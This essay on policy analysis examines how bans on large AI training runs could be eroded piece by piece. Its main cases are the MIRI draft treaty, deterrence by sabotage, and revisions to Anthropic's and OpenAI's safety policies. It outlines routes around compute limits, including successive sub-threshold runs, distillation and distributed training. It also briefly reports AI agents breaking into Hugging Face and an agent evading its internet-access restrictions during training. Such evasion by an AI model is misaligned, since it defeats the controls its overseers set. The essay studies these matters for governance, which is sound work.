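No treaty or law in force forbids developers to train AI models above a certain size. The closest measures are voluntary. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on future ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed industry-wide limits but gave no figure (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

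A binding American law looks unlikely soon. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects President Trump to veto strong rules, and Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him. Any account of how developers might weaken a ban piece by piece therefore has to start from proposed bans.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It sets a main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and a lower limit for post-training, meaning any further training of a finished model. It also requires a register of chip clusters.

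| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, using only approved methods |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Post-training with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |
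| Running an existing model | Allowed |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the register would affect few private individuals. Governments would have 120 days to list their clusters and would then update the list at least every 90 days.

The drafters anticipated some familiar gaps. They count the operations a developer performs or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so low-precision arithmetic does not escape the limit as it escaped the American computer measure of 2006. They also presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to prove intent.

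An earlier proposal, prepared for Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, used the same 10²⁴ limit. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) would exempt a single international research project and let companies train somewhat smaller models if they could show that the models were safe. The project would also update the limit as methods improved. If efficiency triples each year, 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025 achieves as much as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP did in 2023.

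### More efficient algorithms

More efficient algorithms can replace computing power, which is the quantity the ban measures. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study which found that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6. Its researchers estimated each model's capability, then related this to the model's training compute and release date. With compute held fixed, a year of better methods added 0.297 units of capability. Multiplying compute by e, about 2.7, added 0.168 units. A year of progress was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by

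exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Other versions of the calculation gave results from no gain to a factor of 50. When the researchers looked only at models with the best algorithms of their time, the central estimate rose to 9. *The Closing Window*, a 2026 paper by Peter Barnett of MIRI, cites estimates from 3 to 60.

These rates determine how long a fixed limit would keep a given model out of reach. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025. Suppose that a particular model needed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that year, which is 500 times the MIRI limit. If the compute needed falls by a factor g each year, the model fits under the limit after

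t = ln 500 / ln g

years. The last column of the table does the same for a more powerful model that would have needed 100 times as much compute with the methods of 2025.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until the 2025 model fits under 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until the more powerful model fits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9.0 | 15.6 |
| 3 times | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 6 times | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 9 times | 2.8 | 4.9 |
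| 60 times | 1.5 | 2.6 |

The count of years starts in 2025, whether or not a ban has begun. At 6 times a year, a treaty that took effect at the start of 2028 would keep the first model out of reach for only about six more months.

This would not necessarily be a disaster, since the MIRI draft would let people go on running 2025 models anyway. The last column matters more to the draft's aims, but the figure of 100 times is only an illustration, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need.

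A limit could instead be based on the finished model's performance. Pachocki's proposal relies partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. An algorithm that improved a model's predictions would bring the model closer to a perplexity limit, however little compute it used. But perplexity may miss abilities that a model gains from post-training or longer reasoning, and Pachocki suggested combining it with other measurements.

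### How a ban could slow efficiency gains

The table assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same pace under a ban. The MIRI draft would restrict research that greatly reduces the compute needed for general-purpose AI, and its training limit would stop researchers from testing ideas in very large runs. If these rules cut the yearly gain from sixfold to twofold, the first model would take 9 years to fit under the limit instead of 3.5.

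Researchers disagree about how much the training limit would contribute to this. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) examined selected algorithms and found that the most effective advances tended to need large amounts of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also found that gains depend on scale. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient in ten years, but in runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain could be as little as 20 times, which is less than hardware improved over a similar period.

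If better methods show their full value only in large runs, a cap would prevent developers from getting some of that value. But the MIRI limit is a hundred million times 10¹⁶ FLOP, so developers working just below it would probably still get much of it.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Half could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and half could have been developed on eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which supports MIRI's case for restricting research as well. However, the count gives every innovation equal weight, and those that needed more compute may have mattered more.

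Progress may also be too uneven for a yearly average to be a good guide. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 per cent of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to replacing an older kind of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The paper suggests that future progress may depend more on new designs than on small refinements.

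A ban might hold for several years and then lose much of its effect because one discovery sharply reduces the compute needed. The MIRI drafters cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. They worry more about such jumps than about steady progress, which would give governments time to lower the compute limit.

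### Training spread over separate sites

Developers normally train a large model in one cluster, where the chips can exchange data quickly. Distributed training spreads the work over several sites, which replaces the large cluster that inspectors can see but does not reduce the number of operations.

Splitting a forbidden run across ten buildings would not make it legal under the MIRI draft. The draft treats chips in different places as a single cluster if they work on a job together, and it bars members from breaking up a cluster to avoid registering it. A developer who used unregistered sites for a forbidden run would be breaking the rules in secret rather than salami-slicing.

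Distributed training is still relevant to slicing because it also has ordinary uses. A company may connect several data centres because no single one has enough electricity for the whole job, and each improvement in the method would make small clusters more useful to anyone planning a breach. *The Closing Window* notes that leading AI companies and smaller groups still publish research on distributed training. But Barnett treats training a catastrophically dangerous model on many small, permitted clusters as a future possibility.

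The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Under favourable assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take a thousand such clusters a year, even if the connections between them caused no delay. The chips would cost about $500 million at 2025 prices, and a buyer would have to acquire all 16,000 without sellers or governments noticing.

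The draft also caps the total memory of an unregistered cluster at that of 16 H100s, specifically to hinder this kind of training. More efficient algorithms would weaken all of these obstacles because training would need fewer sites.

### More work from permitted models

A developer who cannot train a larger model can try to get more out of an existing one. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each. They had released the weights of many of these, so a ban could not stop people from using those models.

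MIRI's draft sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which changes an existing model's weights, to prevent large modifications to existing models. However, the limit applies to each run, and the draft's definitions and training rules don't specify whether successive runs on the same model count together. Several runs just below the limit could therefore add up to more compute than the draft allows in one run.

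Of all the activities in the draft, training comes closest to Schelling's example of the child who is told to stay out of the water and goes in little by little. Inspectors could partly guard against this, because every run above 10²² FLOP would need their approval and they could refuse one that continued a suspicious series. However, they would not see runs below that threshold.

Using more computing power during inference can improve a model's results without changing its weights, for example by letting it reason at greater length or make repeated attempts at a problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says such methods improve a model's capabilities after training, whereas developers used to rely mostly on more training compute and data.

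In October 2026, for example, Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight computing tasks, according to Business Standard. The model proposed a design, an automated evaluator scored it, and the model tried again, with no human input between rounds. Some of its designs were at least ten times better than published ones. The method relied on a program that could score each attempt, which is much harder to write for problems without a clear measure of success.

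The drafters wrote in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for running them to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement is less secure now. Anthropic has a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model for research on the model's successors, and it would have little reason for the delay if it expected the model to contribute nothing.

Large-scale inference also needs many chips, so much of it would take place in registered clusters. Inspectors could see that the chips were running a model, but they might not know whether it was answering customers or doing forbidden research. The MIRI draft concentrates on the simpler question of whether the chips are training a model or running one.

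With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so the draft would let inspectors slow those connections. They would have to set a much lower speed limit than the 2022 American chip rule did, since that rule did not stop DeepSeek.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from someone else's large training run. Suppose a company used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model before the ban, and a second developer now uses 10²³ FLOP to train a smaller model on that model's answers. The MIRI limits would apply only to the 10²³ FLOP, though much of the smaller model's ability might come from the original training run.

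A run of that size would still need approval. The agreement's technical body could leave distillation off its list of approved methods, since the draft counts ways of generating data as training methods, but nobody would check runs below 10²² FLOP.

The public evidence doesn't settle how far distillation can replace a large training run. The suspicions about Kimi K3, for example, don't show how much of its ability came from copying American models. Developers seldom publish enough about their training data for outsiders to tell.

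Distillation also needs a stronger model to learn from. If a ban stopped anyone from training more powerful models, other developers could still use distillation to catch up with the best existing ones, but distillation alone would give them little help in going further. It would mainly increase the number of developers with capable models, so enforcers would have more developers to watch. A company that sells access to its model can refuse suspicious customers, but it loses that control once it releases the weights.

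### Research under an exempt label

The MIRI draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. Some of these projects could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. The draft also encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and robotics, as long as it does not advance general abilities.

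An exemption could let a developer replace a forbidden project with one that has an acceptable purpose but produces much of the same knowledge. Germany did something similar when it obtained permission to build fast aircraft for air shows. There is no direct evidence of how this would work under an AI ban, because nobody has had to apply for an exemption. But the quantum-circuit work shows how hard it might be to separate acceptable projects from forbidden ones. The task was narrow, but a general-purpose model carried it out, and a developer who improved the model for such tasks might also improve it for others.

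The approval procedure partly determines how easily a doubtful project gets through. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the agreement from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counted a project as approved after 30 days if the regulator had neither answered nor asked for more time. An overworked office could have let a series of projects through by not answering. The later draft requires written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors before training begins.

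The two versions also differ on exemptions. The earlier one required two-thirds of a 15-member council to agree to an exemption. In the later one, the technical body can grant it, but the United States and China each have a veto. This makes it easier for either country to block a suspicious project. But if both countries wanted an exemption for their own companies, the other members could not prevent it.

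Inspectors could check more than a project's label. Developers would have to submit their training code and data for any run above 10²² FLOP, and the draft allows for auditors inside organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from forbidden research. Its drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development. A government could track many of them, but might miss a small group working on an entirely different approach to AI.

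### Slicing and drift

Better algorithms would weaken a ban mostly through unintended drift. A university group that publishes a more efficient training method may only want to save money, but the method makes a limit on computing power less effective against every developer. The MIRI draft would make much of this research illegal, but discoveries made before the ban would remain available. The same is true of methods for distributed training and inference.

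The cases closest to slicing are those in which one developer has to make a series of choices. The developer might do several post-training runs on one model, each just below the limit, or apply repeatedly to exempt work on a general-purpose model. But such a series can be innocent. For example, a hospital might retrain a diagnostic model every few months because it has new patient records.

The training code and data would help inspectors tell these cases apart, at least for runs large enough to need approval. A series of runs that each taught the hospital's model about recent patients would look innocent, but the stated medical purpose would be harder to believe if each run improved the model's general reasoning.

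A developer could also take advantage of drift without causing it, by waiting for others to publish better methods and then training a model that stays just under the limit but would have been impossible to build when the treaty began. Governments would lose the same control whatever the developer's aim, which is why the MIRI draft lets officials adjust the limits.

### What governments could not undo

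*The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and classifies each by how easily governments could reverse it.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new approaches to AI and greater use of inference; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of AI that can operate without human help |
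| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; refusal to accept foreign inspectors; lack of credible penalties |

The classification is Barnett's judgement, though the reasons for it are fairly clear. A government can reverse its decisions about inspectors or penalties, and it can recover hidden chips at great expense, but it can't make researchers everywhere forget a published method.

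A dangerous model would be similarly hard to withdraw. The weights of the best openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Developers also make many copies during training, both on different chips and as saved versions. A government that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival.

Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it might take only a few. Governments that failed to stop the training would then have to watch far smaller clusters.

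Barnett sees no clear point of no return along most of these paths. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and there is no accepted way to test whether a model could drive dangerous AI research by itself. Governments might recognise the decisive step only after it had happened, so Barnett advises them to act early.

That advice may be hard to follow. Uncertainty about the threshold undermined cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, and governments deciding whether to object to another chip shipment or efficient algorithm would know even less about the threshold than those players did.

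### Why AI may be harder to slice than this suggests

The most powerful models still depend on equipment that is difficult to hide. The MIRI drafters expect governments to easily find clusters of more than 100,000 H100 chips from their buildings and electricity use. They think intelligence services could probably find clusters of about 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

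New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for them. Two or three firms make most of the special memory that AI chips use. China is building its own supply chain, but a secret one would be hard to create anywhere. AI chips also last only a few years, so a hidden stock would lose its value unless its owner could keep replacing the chips.

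A frontier training run resembles an interwar battleship in this respect, because a developer today can't get the same result by filling a few offices with chips. *The Closing Window* also notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, although the number of chips elsewhere is growing.

The comparison weakens as algorithms improve, because training the same model then takes a smaller cluster. The table starts with a model that needs 100,000 chips and assumes the same type of chip and the same training time throughout.

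| Cluster needed | Could governments find it? | Years at 3 times a year | Years at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | Easily | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 chips | Probably | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 chips | Unclear | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 100 chips | With difficulty | 6.3 | 3.9 |

At either rate, governments would have a few years when the necessary clusters were large enough to find. A ban that also slowed algorithmic research would extend this period. The visibility of large clusters is therefore a strong reason to doubt that developers could quickly get around a new ban piece by piece, but a much weaker one if the ban keeps the same limits for a decade.

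## Who would act on a small step in AI

Barnett's advice to act early on AI depends on someone being willing to act. With no ban in force, the main candidates are rival states, which could sabotage a project that frightened them, and AI companies, which could stop at limits they have set for themselves.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival that kept control of such a system could dominate every other state, and one that lost control would endanger them all. Other states would therefore disable the project before it was finished. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

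The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back. Sabotage under MAIM, however, is meant to prevent a danger rather than retaliate for an attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible measures by severity. A state would begin with espionage, then secretly degrade a rival's training runs or make its chips fail more often. It would then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, physical attacks on the same targets, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI.

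The clearest trigger for action in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research carried out entirely by AI systems. The paper describes an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and a small lead could become a decisive one.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because large data centres are vulnerable to sabotage and underground ones can take three to five times as long to build. It proposes that states make the standoff safer by explaining in advance how they might respond, building data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. The result would resemble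 a ban enforced by sabotage, though no state would have signed one.

### Why the threat might miss small steps

Such a threat works only if a rival cannot reach superintelligence without crossing a line that others can see. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) questions whether a line around automated research meets this condition. Each new model speeds up researchers' work a little more, so a developer can approach full automation without taking a step that clearly justifies an attack.

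In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" and contrast it with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how the United States might slowly increase its computing capacity and the size of its training runs, so that China never sees a clear moment to intervene.

By Anthropic's count, its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks, a figure that critics cite in Zvi's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. That is well short of full automation, but no point between 26 and 100 per cent would obviously oblige a rival to act.

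Outsiders may also misread what they see. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that spies can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms may matter just as much. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government might sabotage chips that China bought for an ordinary cloud service, or overlook a new design that put China far ahead. Arnold also worries that progress could come too quickly for anyone to check a report before acting on it.

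Even a government that recognised the danger might achieve little. MIRI expects developers to notice interference with a training run and return to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's essay describes, American and Chinese sabotage slowed AI development but never stopped it, though MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small.

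The attacker would also risk a war between nuclear powers. Wildeford and Delaney note that American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. In the model of the defender's choice, a response that is so dangerous and might not succeed is hard to justify over one small step.

### How far the reply succeeds

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers that a recursion is a usable red line and that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. Nobody knows precisely which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring nuclear retaliation, and rivals seem reluctant to test the limit. Governments can clarify their limits through talks and use mild sabotage as a warning.

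Ambiguity can deter, which answers the complaint that MAIM has no precise red line. Schelling's occasional booby trap also deters through uncertainty. But ambiguity deters small steps only if the rival believes the next one might bring a response. The power-grid example involves a sudden, destructive act, and a rival using salami tactics would avoid anything so alarming.

Hendrycks and Khoja note that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage. If it were faster, states could use inspections to enforce earlier limits. This brings them close to MIRI, which recommends drawing red lines around advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power. Such lines are easier to monitor, but a government would have to threaten an attack over facilities that might not be doing anything dangerous yet.

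Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is weakest on observation. They accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but regard this as a problem with any race to superintelligence. This fairly defends MAIM against other policies, but it doesn't help a government recognise which step to answer. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI had already called this circular, because a state may need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Espionage partly solves this problem, since security at most AI companies is lax. Arnold thinks this helps China more than the United States, whose spies would find Chinese companies harder to infiltrate.

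Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage would be useful even if a determined rival kept going, because it would slow the rival, force it to spend money on protection and reveal its intentions. This is more modest than the original paper's expectation that competitors would disable such a project before it was finished.

MAIM has been compared with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The growth of Iran's uranium stock explains the 2025 attacks better than any final step towards a bomb does, so a rival's growing stock of chips may be more likely to provoke a response than a further increase in automation. But the United States and China could both retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

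Delaney roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they suggest that a government planning a ban shouldn't rely on sabotage by rivals to enforce it.

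### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can observe its own work much better than a foreign government can. But if it stops, it bears the whole loss, while competitors that continue may gain.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels and the safeguards each required. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

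Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* removed that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what every developer does, so a careful company that paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

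Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations: when it has clear evidence of a significant lead, but only for as long as the lead lasts, and when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. The policy does not promise to stop in a close race with a careless competitor, the situation that originally worried Anthropic. Close races are common, judging by the account of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who describes the leading American companies as often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

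The company's argument resembles that of a state that gains nothing from a treaty until enough others join. Critics objected mainly that the first version of the policy had not included such a condition. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter called the move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive". The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regretted the change but preferred that the company withdraw its promise openly rather than quietly break it later.

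### Eight revisions

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between 2023 and July 2026. Several revisions loosened one part while tightening another. The table draws on the policy texts and the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Longer gap between full evaluations; no fixed safety margin | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
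| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause alone | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Narrower reading of the AI research threshold | None |
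| 3.2, April 2026 | None | An oversight trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | AI must replace scarce weapons experts, not just help a team | Covers weapons as harmful as COVID-19, not only far worse ones |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold narrowed again; fewer staff see full reports | Anthropic must disclose when it removes material from public reports |

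Such changes are more likely to be salami-slicing if they loosened the rule, if they came as the company approached its limit, and if no one ever decided on the total change.

Some of the loosening had a practical explanation. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were less useful. The company has also taken on new work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. The roadmap's goals are public targets, though, which the policy does not treat as firm commitments.

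Some changes were more awkwardly timed. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its third-level security standard, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. It said the main danger was large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risk.

Similarly, two weeks before dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic (2026) said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic concluded that its latest model had not crossed it, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model anyway.

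This timing suggests a motive but doesn't prove one, because companies learn most about a badly drawn limit when they get close to it, which is also when they have the strongest reason to move it.

### A threshold that kept moving

The threshold for automated research is the closest thing to salami-slicing in the record. In February 2026 Anthropic defined it as the point at which a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April the company clarified that this meant overall progress in AI capabilities. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice as much research does not necessarily bring twice as much progress.

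In July Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if AI tools made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. If progress without AI tools would have fallen to half its former rate, and the tools restored it, AI would have doubled the rate of progress, but the company would not have crossed this part of the threshold. The July text also includes another test, which a model would meet if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

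Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and steady progress may continue at the same pace. It also wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Other researchers have the same difficulty, and one interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) observed that making a red line more concrete separates it further from the danger people are worried about.

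Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay and the policy's minimum requirement for outside review of heavily redacted risk reports apply only to "highly capable" models, which the threshold is meant to define. A narrower definition can therefore postpone all three at once.

Anthropic made the changes publicly, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on them. But the policy requires the company to record only how each version differs from the previous one, so a reader who wants to know how far the rule has moved since 2023 has to add up the changes.

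Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, made a list of this kind in 2026. According to Zvi, it included the company's decision to drop its promise to pause, and a weaker compliance document with no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that were costly to Anthropic, including support for a California safety law, strict filtering of biological content and a delay to the Mythos model.

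Anthropic announced the removal of the promise to pause as a complete rewrite and defended it openly, so it was not salami-slicing. The later changes to the research threshold look more like slices, since they were small, came close to the limit and mostly made it harder to reach. But there is no evidence that Anthropic planned them as a series, and the difficulty of defining automated research would be enough to explain them without such a plan, so on this evidence they are better described as drift.

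### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI took a different approach when it revised its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. A new clause allowed it to reduce its required safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, publicly acknowledge that it was reducing its safeguards, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain stronger than the other developer's.

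The clause loosened the policy, though OpenAI adopted it openly and attached conditions. OpenAI's reason was that its safeguards achieve less once a similar system is available elsewhere without such safeguards. The company was also close to a limit when it adopted the clause. Three months later, it treated a product as high-risk in biology for the first time.

The main risk of such a clause is repeated use. If several companies had one, each could lower its safeguards to slightly above those of a less careful competitor, and the next could then do the same. Every reduction might meet the clause's conditions while the industry moved towards the standards of its least careful member. The public acknowledgement would at least let outsiders follow the decline.

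### The pauses of 2026

Despite these revisions, both companies stopped some of their work in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks. The pause covered only the training meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

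OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, the pause applied to training, evaluation and use with tools, but only for the company's most capable models. OpenAI gave no date for resuming, and the Associated Press reported that the company would wait until it was confident in additional safeguards.

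Each of OpenAI's two pauses followed a specific incident. This fits the theory of salami-slicing, which holds that a sudden breach is easier to respond to than gradual change. Anthropic's decision in November is a partial exception, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He said the company wanted to protect its model weights better and strengthen its work on alignment with human values. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

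News reports differ on what Anthropic stopped. Mathur describes a delay to the next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company that only stops releasing models can still train more powerful ones and use them in its own research. Pre-training was due to begin in January 2027, but HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress.

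Anthropic had no general obligation to pause by then, so the delay shows that a company may act without one. Anthropic may also have been partly following its policy. Earlier in November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had activated part of that policy.

In each case, however, the company chose what to stop and kept the power to decide when to restart. Amodei has asked for a law that would give regulators some of that power, including the power to block training and commercial releases. Calvin objected that an earlier draft bill from Anthropic would have made it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous system and would have overridden many state laws.

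## Rules that count small steps together

No one is required to measure how far Anthropic's safety policy has moved in total. Lawmakers have faced the same problem with bank deposits, company mergers and missiles. Some of their rules add small steps together or compare each step with a fixed starting point. Others leave extra time for a late response or are broad enough that fewer steps fall outside them.

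### Splitting a cash deposit

American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, under rules that go back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. A customer with $18,000 might try to avoid a report by depositing $9,000 twice. If she does this on one day, and the bank knows that both deposits are hers, it has to add them together and report the total. In 1986, Congress made it a crime to engage in what lawyers call structuring, which is splitting a transaction to avoid a report, even over several days or banks.

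Calculating the daily total takes only arithmetic, but a structuring charge depends on the customer's purpose. In 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf took $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay part of a gambling debt. When the casino told him it would have to report the payment, he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each from several banks. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because the government had not shown he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress changed the law within months, so prosecutors now need to prove only that the person was trying to avoid the report.

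The rule also catches people who have committed no other crime. For years the Internal Revenue Service seized the accounts of small businesses that kept their deposits below $10,000. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that most of the money in the cases it sampled came from lawful sources. In 2019 Congress barred the agency from making such seizures unless the money came from a crime or the owner was hiding one.

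A limit on AI training could use both kinds of rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, would permit twelve monthly post-training runs that together use about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than it allows for training a new model. A yearly cap on total compute would close this gap without requiring proof of intent. But it would also count innocent updates, such as those a hospital makes to its diagnostic model, so the hospital would need a way to ask for an exemption.

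### Mergers that nobody had to report

Officials can add up small steps only if they hear about them. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the American government before large mergers. In 2001 the main threshold for notification rose from $15 million to $50 million. A smaller merger that harmed competition was still illegal, but the authorities no longer learned about it in advance. Notifications fell from 4,926 in the 2000 fiscal year to 1,187 in 2002, partly because companies were merging less.

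In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann studied the change. Among the newly exempt mergers, enforcement fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes nearly all of the rise to companies responding to the lack of scrutiny. The study shows that raising a reporting threshold can change what companies do even when the underlying ban stays the same, but it does not show that companies split large mergers into small ones.

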